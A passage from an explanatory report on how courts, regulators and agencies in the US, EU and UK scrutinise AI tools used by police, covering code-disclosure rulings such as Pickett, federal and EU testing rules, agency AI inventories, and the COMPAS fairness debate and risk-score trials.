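Defendants often have to show that the code is "necessary" to their case, a higher standard than for most subpoenas. In The Hill's *How AI risks creating a ‘black box’*, Wexler calls this a Catch-22, since it may be impossible to prove that information is necessary without having seen it. Courts have treated other digital records similarly. *Digital Evidence Generated by Consumer Products* describes *Quinones v. United States*, in which a man complained that his lawyer had never sought location data that might have supported his defence. The court rejected the complaint partly because he had not indicated that the data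 existed.

Police can also claim a right to keep their methods secret. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, criticises a doctrine that lets prosecutors use the results of secret investigative methods without telling the defence how the methods work.

The leading decision in favour of access to a program's code is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. Police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person. They arrested Pickett nearby and found a revolver along his route. Analysts could not interpret the DNA on the revolver with conventional methods, so prosecutors sent the data to a company whose program, TrueAllele, estimates how likely it is that a particular person contributed to a mixed sample. The program's results linked Pickett to the gun. The company's co-founder testified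 for the prosecution, but the trial judge refused to let the defence see the code.

The appeals court reversed. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," wrote Judge Fasciale, who five years later wrote the facial recognition ruling in *Miles*. He ordered access under a protective order. His main example was New York City's own DNA program, which the city had used in thousands of prosecutions before a review of its code found it unreliable. (The court also cited coding errors in a rival product, STRmix. STRmix (2021) complained that some of what the court had been told about it was wrong.)

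*Pickett* does not give every defendant access. The defence must show a "particularized need", which judges assess by looking at:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's secrets;
4. anything else particular to the case.

*Pickett* concerned a hearing on whether an expert's testimony based on new DNA software was reliable enough to admit, so a police force that used a classifier's label only as a lead could argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

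### Running the model matters more than reading its code

Even if *Pickett* applied, a language model's source code would be of little use to the boy's expert. Programmers write a DNA program's rules for interpreting a sample into its code, so an expert can find mistakes in those rules by reading it. A language model's core code can fit into a few hundred lines, which mostly multiply and add numbers. How the model classifies "light up the gym" depends on its weights, which the expert can't interpret.

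The ordinary software around the model is worth reading because it might truncate long conversations, or assign "urgent threat" whenever the model refuses to answer. The other records that the *Pickett* court ordered disclosed, such as test results, bug reports and change logs, would also be useful.

A request to run the model is easier to defend than a request for its code, because running the model reveals only its answers, and the supplier already sells that access to its customers. Companies worry that rivals could copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers, but the boy's expert needs only a couple of thousand. The police can protect the messages by running the test on their own system. The lawyer can also tell the judge which versions she wants to run and why, which helps with the first two *Pickett* factors.

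### Who pays for the expert?

At current prices, the computing for these tests might cost a few dollars, but the expert's time costs much more. Twenty hours at an assumed $300 an hour would come to $6,000. Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, have little money or time for this. A 1973 American standard allows one lawyer up to 150 felony cases a year, which leaves less than 14 hours for each.

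In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required the state to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity was likely to be a significant issue at trial. Many courts have extended the principle to other experts, but they usually require defendants to show why they need one, and a lawyer may have to hire an expert to explain the need.

One public defender's office could test a widely used tool and share its method, so that the next lawyer would only have to repeat the test with her client's messages and the local prompt. But court cases are a slow way to supervise software. *AI at Trial and on Appeal* (Neubauer and Thompson, 2025), a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, points out that cases can take years and that rulings may apply only to one technology or unusual set of facts. Neubauer is a defence lawyer and Thompson works for the ministry responsible for prosecutions,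 so this criticism doesn't come only from the defence.

### The European right to an explanation

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation without a trial. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can ask whoever used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision relies on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

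Under the EU's AI Act, whether a police tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* gives the European Commission's examples of high-risk tools, including those that estimate the danger to a victim of domestic violence, judge a witness's credibility, or flag people's online posts for possible extremist links. The Commission generally excludes tools that sort child abuse material by priority or look for similar crimes. The Act's high-risk list has a separate entry for systems that classify emergency calls.

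Tools for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if they profile people. The tool that searched the boy's phone is a borderline case. Police could argue that it only finds relevant messages, while his lawyer could argue that it evaluates him as a possible attacker, which would count as profiling. Suppliers assess for themselves whether a tool falls outside the category, according to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

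EU or national law can also restrict the right under Article 86, for example to protect an investigation, and the right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Its timing is also unclear. An amending law postponed the main rules on these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a person could argue that it already applies. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts most systems already in use until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

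The Act doesn't define a meaningful explanation, but the EU's top court has considered a similar question under general data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose. General data protection law doesn't cover criminal investigations, but if courts read Article 86 the same way, police might have to test how changing the input changes the classification, much as the boy's expert did.

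### Limits on automated decisions

The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate EU law, governs how police use personal data. *Article 11 Automated individual decision-making* (2020), part of the directive, requires member states to prohibit decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, which must include the right to have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, require further protection.

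The word "solely" excludes most uses of a classifier, because an officer usually reads the label before deciding what to do. But in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's top court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where lenders relied on it heavily. That ruling came under general data protection law, but the wording is similar. If officers accept nearly every label, a suspect could make the same argument. The argument is even stronger when software sends a report to a folder nobody opens, because no human takes part.

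The United Kingdom once had a similar ban, but Parliament loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Police there now have more freedom to automate decisions that don't use sensitive data, if they offer safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

### The case for models that people can read

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) propose that governments use models people can understand, which would avoid many of these difficulties. Courts have tolerated opaque software partly because they assume it is more accurate. Garrett and Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that this is a myth, at least for data that fit in a table, such as ages and criminal records.

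Garrett and Rudin describe a model that predicts whether a person will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. They report that this short rule was as accurate as a commercial product that could use up to 137 inputs. A defendant can check his age and record against the rule and argue that the rule is unfair. With an opaque model, a clerk's typing error might go unnoticed. Garrett and Rudin would therefore make the government justify any use of an opaque model in a criminal case.

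Tips and messages don't fit in a table, and Garrett and Rudin themselves write that neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. A readable program could add up published weights for words such as "gun" and "Friday", but it couldn't distinguish a plan for lighting from a plan for a shooting. Garrett and Rudin cite an image classifier that was as accurate as opaque ones and could show which features of a bird had led it to answer "red-bellied woodpecker". Highlighting the words "light up the gym" would show the boy's lawyer what the model had relied on, but not why it had classified them as a threat.

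A compromise is to split the task. A language model could answer narrow questions about each tip, such as whether it names a date, a place or a weapon, and whether anyone states an intention to hurt people. A published table would then turn the answers into a score. If the model wrongly answered "yes" to the question about intention, the boy's lawyer could point to that answer and to the sentence it came from. The model would still be opaque, but a judge could check each answer against the text.

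This design could miss a danger that none of the questions covers. A police force can measure on its own past tips whether the design would miss more than an unrestricted model. Garrett and Rudin's burden of proof would work well here, so a force that wants the less readable system should have to show that it is better.

### People who are never charged

If police visit a boy because of a classifier's label and then leave him alone, he has no trial at which to challenge the label. He may not know the label exists, and it may stay in a file that another officer reads next year. In the United States, the federal Privacy Act lets agencies exempt criminal investigation records from the rules that let people see and correct their records. He could sue over an unlawful search, but he would first have to find out what led to it.

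In Britain and the EU, people can ask what data the police hold about them and have errors corrected, but police can refuse to protect an investigation. In the EU, a person can then ask the data protection regulator to check the file, though the regulator may tell them only that it has checked. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, lists errors, opacity and obstacles to using these rights among the system's problems. Even a successful request might not remove the label, because the police could say the file accurately records that the software produced the words "urgent threat".

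Victims may want to challenge a classification that gives their report low priority, but American law gives them little legal basis for doing so. Suppose a woman reports that her former partner is following her, and the model puts her report at the back of the queue. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother repeatedly asked the police to enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had taken their three daughters. He killed the girls that night. The Supreme Court held that she had no due process right to have the order enforced. A woman with only a low-ranked report and no restraining order would have a weaker claim.

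European human rights law is more favourable to her. Police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. She could argue that they ought to have known what was in a report they had received, even if nobody had opened it. England and Wales also let victims ask for a review of a decision not to prosecute, but the police scheme covers only cases where officers have interviewed a suspect. In the EU, Article 86 may help victims more than suspects, because the Commission's examples of high-risk tools include tools that assess the danger to victims of domestic violence.

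Police could tell victims who file a report how urgently a language model ranked it, and let them ask an officer to read it again. Some would exaggerate to move up the queue, and the extra reading would take time. But a woman who reports abuse knows things about her former partner that the model wasn't given, and she can correct a mistake while it still matters.

Police can't always tell a suspect about a label without ruining the investigation, but they could tell him afterwards. American wiretap law already works this way. Judges must generally ensure that people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after the order ends, though they can postpone the notice for good cause. Under a similar rule for people whom police visit or search because of a classifier, the boy could at least explain about the dance before the next officer reads his file.

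## Who must test a tool before police may use it?

A notice sent afterwards would have reached the boy with the tripod only after police had come to his door. Testing the classifier before the force adopted it might have prevented the visit, and could also protect people who never learn that a model ranked them. Most police forces have no clear legal duty to run such a test. American federal agencies do, but each decides which of its tools the duty covers.

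### The federal rule

The federal duty to test comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to agencies in April 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to adopt AI faster but set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A tool is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

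The memo presumes that some law enforcement uses qualify, including identifying suspects, producing risk assessments about individuals, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, applying digital forensic techniques, detecting weapons or violent activity, and making decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Another entry covers translation that directly informs an agency's decision. A model that searches a suspect's phone seems to count as digital forensics, but the list does not mention using a model to sort tips.

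The presumption applies to a listed use only if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency can agree that its software identifies suspects and still argue that the presumption does not apply, because officers base their decisions on something else.

Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment covering the quality of the data and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memo requires an agency that rents a model to test it even without access to the code. The agency can send the service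 test questions and study the answers, much as the boy's expert did, or have the supplier run the agency's test data.

However, the memo sets no minimum accuracy. An agency could find that only 15 per cent of a tool's flags are correct, sign the form and still use the tool. The right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know about the tool. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skipped the test, a defendant could not rely on the memo to exclude evidence. The safeguards don't apply to intelligence agencies or to pilots of limited scale and duration. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risks or seriously impede critical operations.

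### Who decides that a tool is not high-impact?

If an official concludes that a tool on the presumed list does not meet the definition, the official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. OMB sees that document only on request, though the agency is supposed to publish a summary with its reasons.

ICE has used ELITE, a Palantir tool, since June 2025. Its language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that deportation officers can find people. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, shows that the department presumed the tool was high-impact and then determined that it was not. DHS reasoned that the output is only address data, and that officers check it and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

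Whether the output is only address data is disputed. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares DHS's account with internal ICE material that the news site 404 Media reviewed. According to that material, ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile dossiers on them and score how likely an address is to be current. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. If so, ELITE helps determine which neighbourhoods officers go to, and that seems to make it a principal basis for their being there. But the memo covers only a system's AI functions, and DHS may be describing the language model accurately while the rest of ELITE does the mapping. A privacy assessment might have settled this, but the government never published the one the law required, according to *ICE Gave New Hires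 Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

The argument that people check the output is weaker, because under the memo a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. DHS had also relied on human review under the previous federal rules. Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that an output can still contribute to a prosecution after a person has reviewed it. In 2024 DHS first classified 33 per cent of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to 20 per cent, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

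The ICE tip tool has the simpler label "not high-impact", and DHS gives no reason for it in the entry. The department apparently thought the tool was not on the presumed list, in which case it did not have to justify the label. That view is defensible if an analyst reads every tip promptly, whatever category the model recommends. But the model also summarises foreign-language tips in English, and an analyst who sets a tip's priority from that summary is relying on something very close to translation. The memo's list of risks includes cases where AI "silently declines to take an action", and leaving a genuine tip at the back of a queue has much the same effect.

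DHS accepts the high-impact label for many tools, including 35 of its law enforcement uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for such tools or stop using them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS's July update raised only one tool to high-impact, an airport screening assistant. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without explanation and erased the safeguard information it had published. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.

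An agency under pressure can avoid testing a tool by relabelling it, which takes much less work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the government's minimal transparency standards.

### What the Justice Department withholds

The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, listed 315 AI uses for 2025 and labelled 114 of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Hansen reports in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* that 188 uses were active and about 62 per cent of the deployed ones were for law enforcement.

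The department acknowledged withholding some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it. It applied Freedom of Information Act standards and published partial entries rather than leave the affected tools out. A blank field could therefore mean either that nobody tested the tool or that the department won't disclose the result.

Fifty of the uses belonged to the FBI, which labelled nine of them high-impact and had not completed the required impact assessment for any of the nine. Those nine support identity checks, biometric matching, translation and vehicle identification, so the FBI's score for incoming tips is apparently not among them. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported that all but one came from suppliers that the inventory does not name. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but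 paperwork isn’t keeping up* describes a 2024 audit, which warned that products from suppliers may contain AI that the FBI lacks the technical details to verify.

By August 2026 the FBI had approved 139 uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026), while the Justice Department had missed the April deadline and still not posted an update. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said that a review board handles testing for every use, so there may be good tests that the public can't see. She also said the bureau designs its tools so it can "plug and play" different models. That avoids dependence on one supplier, but each new model would need its own test.

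### The European list and the European ban

The European Union's AI Act puts much of the duty to test on the supplier. Its list of high-risk law enforcement uses covers tools that:

- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- work as polygraphs or similar instruments;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, other than by profiling alone, or assess personality traits or past criminal behaviour;
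- profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime.

A program that compares two witness interviews and marks one as less believable is evaluating evidence. A program that sorts tips by urgency probably isn't, unless its score partly reflects whether the caller seems truthful. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks allows the same kind of argument as "principal basis" does in the United States.

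The supplier of a high-risk tool must test it before sale, use suitable data, build in logging and state how accurate it is. Suppliers of most non-biometric police tools certify their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Before first using the tool, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amending law postponed them.

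The Act's ban on some crime prediction has applied since February 2025, and the delay did not affect it. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A program that used age, marks and hobbies to score every pupil at the boy's school on their risk of committing a crime would break this rule. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Running the boy's tip through a classifier would probably fall outside the ban, because the software would assess a report about particular words and a particular bag.

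### Britain's pause

The United Kingdom has no comparable list. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre to develop, pilot and expand police use of AI in England and Wales (Walker-Smith, *PoliceAI*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) put the potential saving at the equivalent of 3,000 officers.

News of a pause had come out a few days before the launch. According to International Business Times UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), which cited the Financial Times, several forces had started using commercial AI tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. Alex Murray, the centre's head, confirmed the pause only for several forces, though some coverage implied that every force in England and Wales had to stop. The reports identify only one paused use, preparing court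 statements, and do not mention sorting tips or searching phones.

It is unclear whether the pause still stands. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an August article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, treated it as current. The Welsh site Nation.Cymru reprinted the article on 24 October, but that is weak evidence of what forces were doing by then. Nobody appears to have announced an end to the pause or said what a force must show before it can resume using AI.

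PoliceAI also develops its own tools. It is working on software to prepare and quality-check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. A force that gave up a commercial product could therefore receive PoliceAI's next year, and the body responsible for urging caution would have a stake in the rollout.

British equality law comes closest to imposing a duty to test. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a force had breached the Equality Act 2010 because it never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The same reasoning should require a force to check a tip classifier for racial bias, including bias against dialects closely linked to race. This reasoning would not help much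 against a classifier that performs equally badly for every group.

### American state and local police

M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, but state and local police make most American arrests. The University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), an overview of AI in criminal justice, found no dedicated federal AI regulation as of March 2026 and described a growing body of state rules on AI in court. No state appears to have a general rule requiring police to test a language model classifier before using it, though Washington State requires agencies to test facial recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects.

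Virginia's 2025 law, House Bill 1642, requires a human to make decisions about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, but it does not require anyone to test the tool. People can still challenge an AI recommendation in any way the law already allows. An official who accepted every recommendation after a glance would seem to comply. The law also does not cover an officer's earlier decision to visit the boy or search his phone.

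Some police departments are voluntarily waiting for rules and proof that AI works before they use it, while officers in some New Jersey towns already draft reports with it (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026).

### Is the delay worth it?

Police have often bought software first and learned how well it worked later, if at all. The Oxford overview describes Cybercheck, a tool meant to link suspects to crime scenes through online data. Police have used it in nearly 8,000 cases. Its founder testified in an Ohio murder trial that its conclusions were 98.2 per cent accurate, but gave no source for the figure. The crime prediction software Geolitica made 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and fewer than 100 matched a recorded crime of the predicted type. Most small areas are quiet on most shifts, so a fair test would compare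 the software's predictions with the places officers would have chosen themselves. A police department could have made that comparison on old crime records before using the software to direct patrols.

Testing has a cost as well. Suppose a force receives 10,000 tips a year, 100 of them genuine, and a test would take eight weeks. About 15 genuine tips arrive in that time, and a classifier that catches 90 per cent would have moved about 14 of them to the front of the queue. Now suppose that a poorly worded prompt would have cut the catch rate to 70 per cent. Without a test, the force would miss 20 more genuine tips a year, or 40 over two years. If q is the chance that the test finds such a fault, and the force counts only genuine tips, the test is worth the wait when

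q × 40 > 14

so q has to be above 35 per cent. That is a high bar, and a force with a long backlog has a reasonable argument for starting at once.

The argument is weaker if the test is quick. Officers could check the labels on 100 genuine tips and 900 harmless ones from earlier years in about 33 hours, at two minutes each. If the whole test took two weeks instead of eight, q would need to be only about 9 per cent. The Boston experiment, in which rewording a prompt removed nearly all of one model's flags, suggests that serious faults in untested prompts are more common than that. The calculation also leaves out people like the boy. A fault that raised the false positive rate from 5 to 10 per cent would flag another 495 harmless tips a year, and few of the people named in them would have a court hearing where they could complain.

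A classifier that passed its test would still flag some harmless tips, but an officer who went to someone's home because of a flag would at least know how often such flags are wrong.

Large organisations seem able to meet a testing deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every safeguard field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, though a completed form is weak evidence of good testing. A town with ten officers would need help from a state agency or a neighbouring force.

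In an emergency, the AI Act lets police start using a high-risk tool before they have authorisation, provided they apply for it without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the results. A force with an ordinary backlog could run a trial period in which officers still read every tip and the classifier only sets the order. Urgent tips would get earlier attention from the first day, and the force would find out which genuine tips the model had ranked low. Officers would save no reading time until the trial ended.

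## What carries over from the dispute about risk-assessment algorithms?

Researchers have run trials of risk-assessment tools, an older kind of software, but nobody appears to have published a trial of a language model that sorts tips for police. A risk-assessment tool uses statistics to score a person's chance of reoffending or missing court, usually from a fixed list of factors such as age and past convictions. American judges have used these scores for years in setting bail and, in some states, in sentencing.

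### ProPublica and COMPAS

COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe, rates defendants from one to ten. (It is the product with up to 137 inputs that Garrett and Rudin matched with a short rule about age and prior crimes.) In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of five or more as a flag. Its figures give these rates:

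| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the scores biased because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because about six in ten flagged people in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this defense suited the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants the tool had wrongly classified would see the matter very differently.

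*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica kept some reoffenders in its data whom it should have left out, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains. But with the lower reoffending rate and the same error rates, precision, the share of all flags that are right, would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent.

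### Why the two standards conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why a tool generally can't meet both standards. Her proof uses an identity that holds for any classifier:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision (positive predictive value) and FNR is the false negative rate.

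Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. Those 325 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43 per cent. In the other group the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 195 of the 300 reoffenders and 130 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 19 per cent.

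The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never flags a harmless person. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores at about the same time. The same arithmetic applies to judges who predict reoffending without software.

The proof doesn't justify every gap between groups. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate as it did for white defendants, but the base rate for Black defendants, its false positive rate would have been about 38 per cent. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap between 23 and 45 per cent, but not all of it. Part of that difference may itself come from where police patrol, because the base rates measure arrests, not crimes.

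A police force can use the identity to check a supplier's claim that a gap in error rates is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a tip classifier's false positive rate was twice as high for tips in a minority dialect. If genuine threats were also twice as common among those tips, precision could be about 15 per cent for both groups, and the supplier could fairly attribute the gap to the difference in base rates. If the base rates are equal, as they were in the example, the gap exists because the tool is worse at classifying tips in the dialect. A supplier who cites the impossibility result should therefore have to show that the base rates differ, which is difficult when nobody investigates most tips.

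### Loomis and his score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and a reminder that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

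In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the score had denied him due process for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The score described how people like him tended to behave, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. It also took his sex into account.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, she wrote that Loomis could see the 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 arrests, and could challenge any that were wrong. This answers his objection only in part, because he could confirm the 12 arrests and still not know how much they raised his score. On individual sentencing, she held that a judge could consider group data alongside other factors. On sex, she thought that a tool that ignored it would misjudge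 both men and women, and she found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex in sentencing him.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. It also required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. In Loomis's case, the court found that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". After the sentencing, the judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, a claim that is almost impossible for a defendant to disprove.

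Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and carry five written cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
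- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- The developer designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

### Do written warnings work?

These cautions warn judges without indicating how wary they should be. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) proposes attaching a more exact notice to a "high risk for violence" flag, stating that such flags are right about one time in nine. That is his estimate for a typical tool when 3 per cent of defendants go on to commit a violent offence.

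Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* gives little reason to expect that either notice would change decisions. In its experiment, 878 Americans with jury experience judged fifty real cases with known outcomes. The Wisconsin warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language and information about the low accuracy of machine predictions made almost no difference. When the researchers added feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphic warnings, participants followed the advice less often, but mainly when it was closer to the truth.

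The participants were not judges, who may read a warning more carefully, and they were deciding bail, not sentences. Still, the study directly tested the Wisconsin warnings, and the results are discouraging for any police force that hopes to deal with errors by putting "AI can make mistakes" above a label. An officer who reads that warning learns that some labels are wrong, but not which ones.

### What judges did with the scores

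Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million criminal cases before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but by early 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges were "going back to their prior ways". A comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of the scores from that of other changes in the same law, but the fading increase suggests that judges gradually stopped following the tool.

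Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky's experience with Virginia's and concluded that the effect of these tools depends heavily on how judges use them. Virginia introduced its score for sentencing in 2002, hoping to divert the least risky quarter of non-violent offenders from prison. Comparing sentences before and after, they found that people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, but they found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were also consistently lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Judges who ignored the tool were therefore not necessarily mistaken, because a prediction of reoffending does not measure how much punishment someone deserves.

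The best-known randomised trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on a person's age and criminal history. Kosuke Imai and colleagues explain the method in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and its recommendation. In the other cases, the judge decided without it.

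The printout had some influence on the judge. In an interim analysis of 1,891 cases, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge went against the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 25 per cent after seeing it. The judge's error rate did not improve. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. Among defendants whose score for new crime was five out of six, 45 per cent avoided cash bail when the score was available and 58 per cent when it wasn't. But 28 per cent of all defendants in the score group committed new crimes, against 27 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The score did not significantly change missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

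Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if the court required it. If so, even a perfect prediction could not have prevented much crime. (Judges may also behave differently because they are in a trial, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on Dane County to show how this could distort the measured effect.)

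A newer trial in Utah found a shift in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges released 23.6 per cent of people without cash bail when they saw the PSA, compared with 18.3 per cent when they didn't. Utah's judges were harsher than the tool, whereas the judge in Dane County was more lenient, so a score that pulls judges towards its recommendations can mean more bail in one place and less in another. Whether Utah's decisions got better depends on values, and Imai and colleagues find that the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

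They also criticise what risk scores predict. A score predicts what a person will do if nobody intervenes, but a judge needs to know whether intervening would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, bail would stop some from offending, and it would push others into it. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups. Classifying tips raises the same problem. Police can't tell from an "urgent threat" label whether a visit from armed officers would calm a teenager or make him more dangerous, and a call to his school might do more good.

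### Problems that language models share

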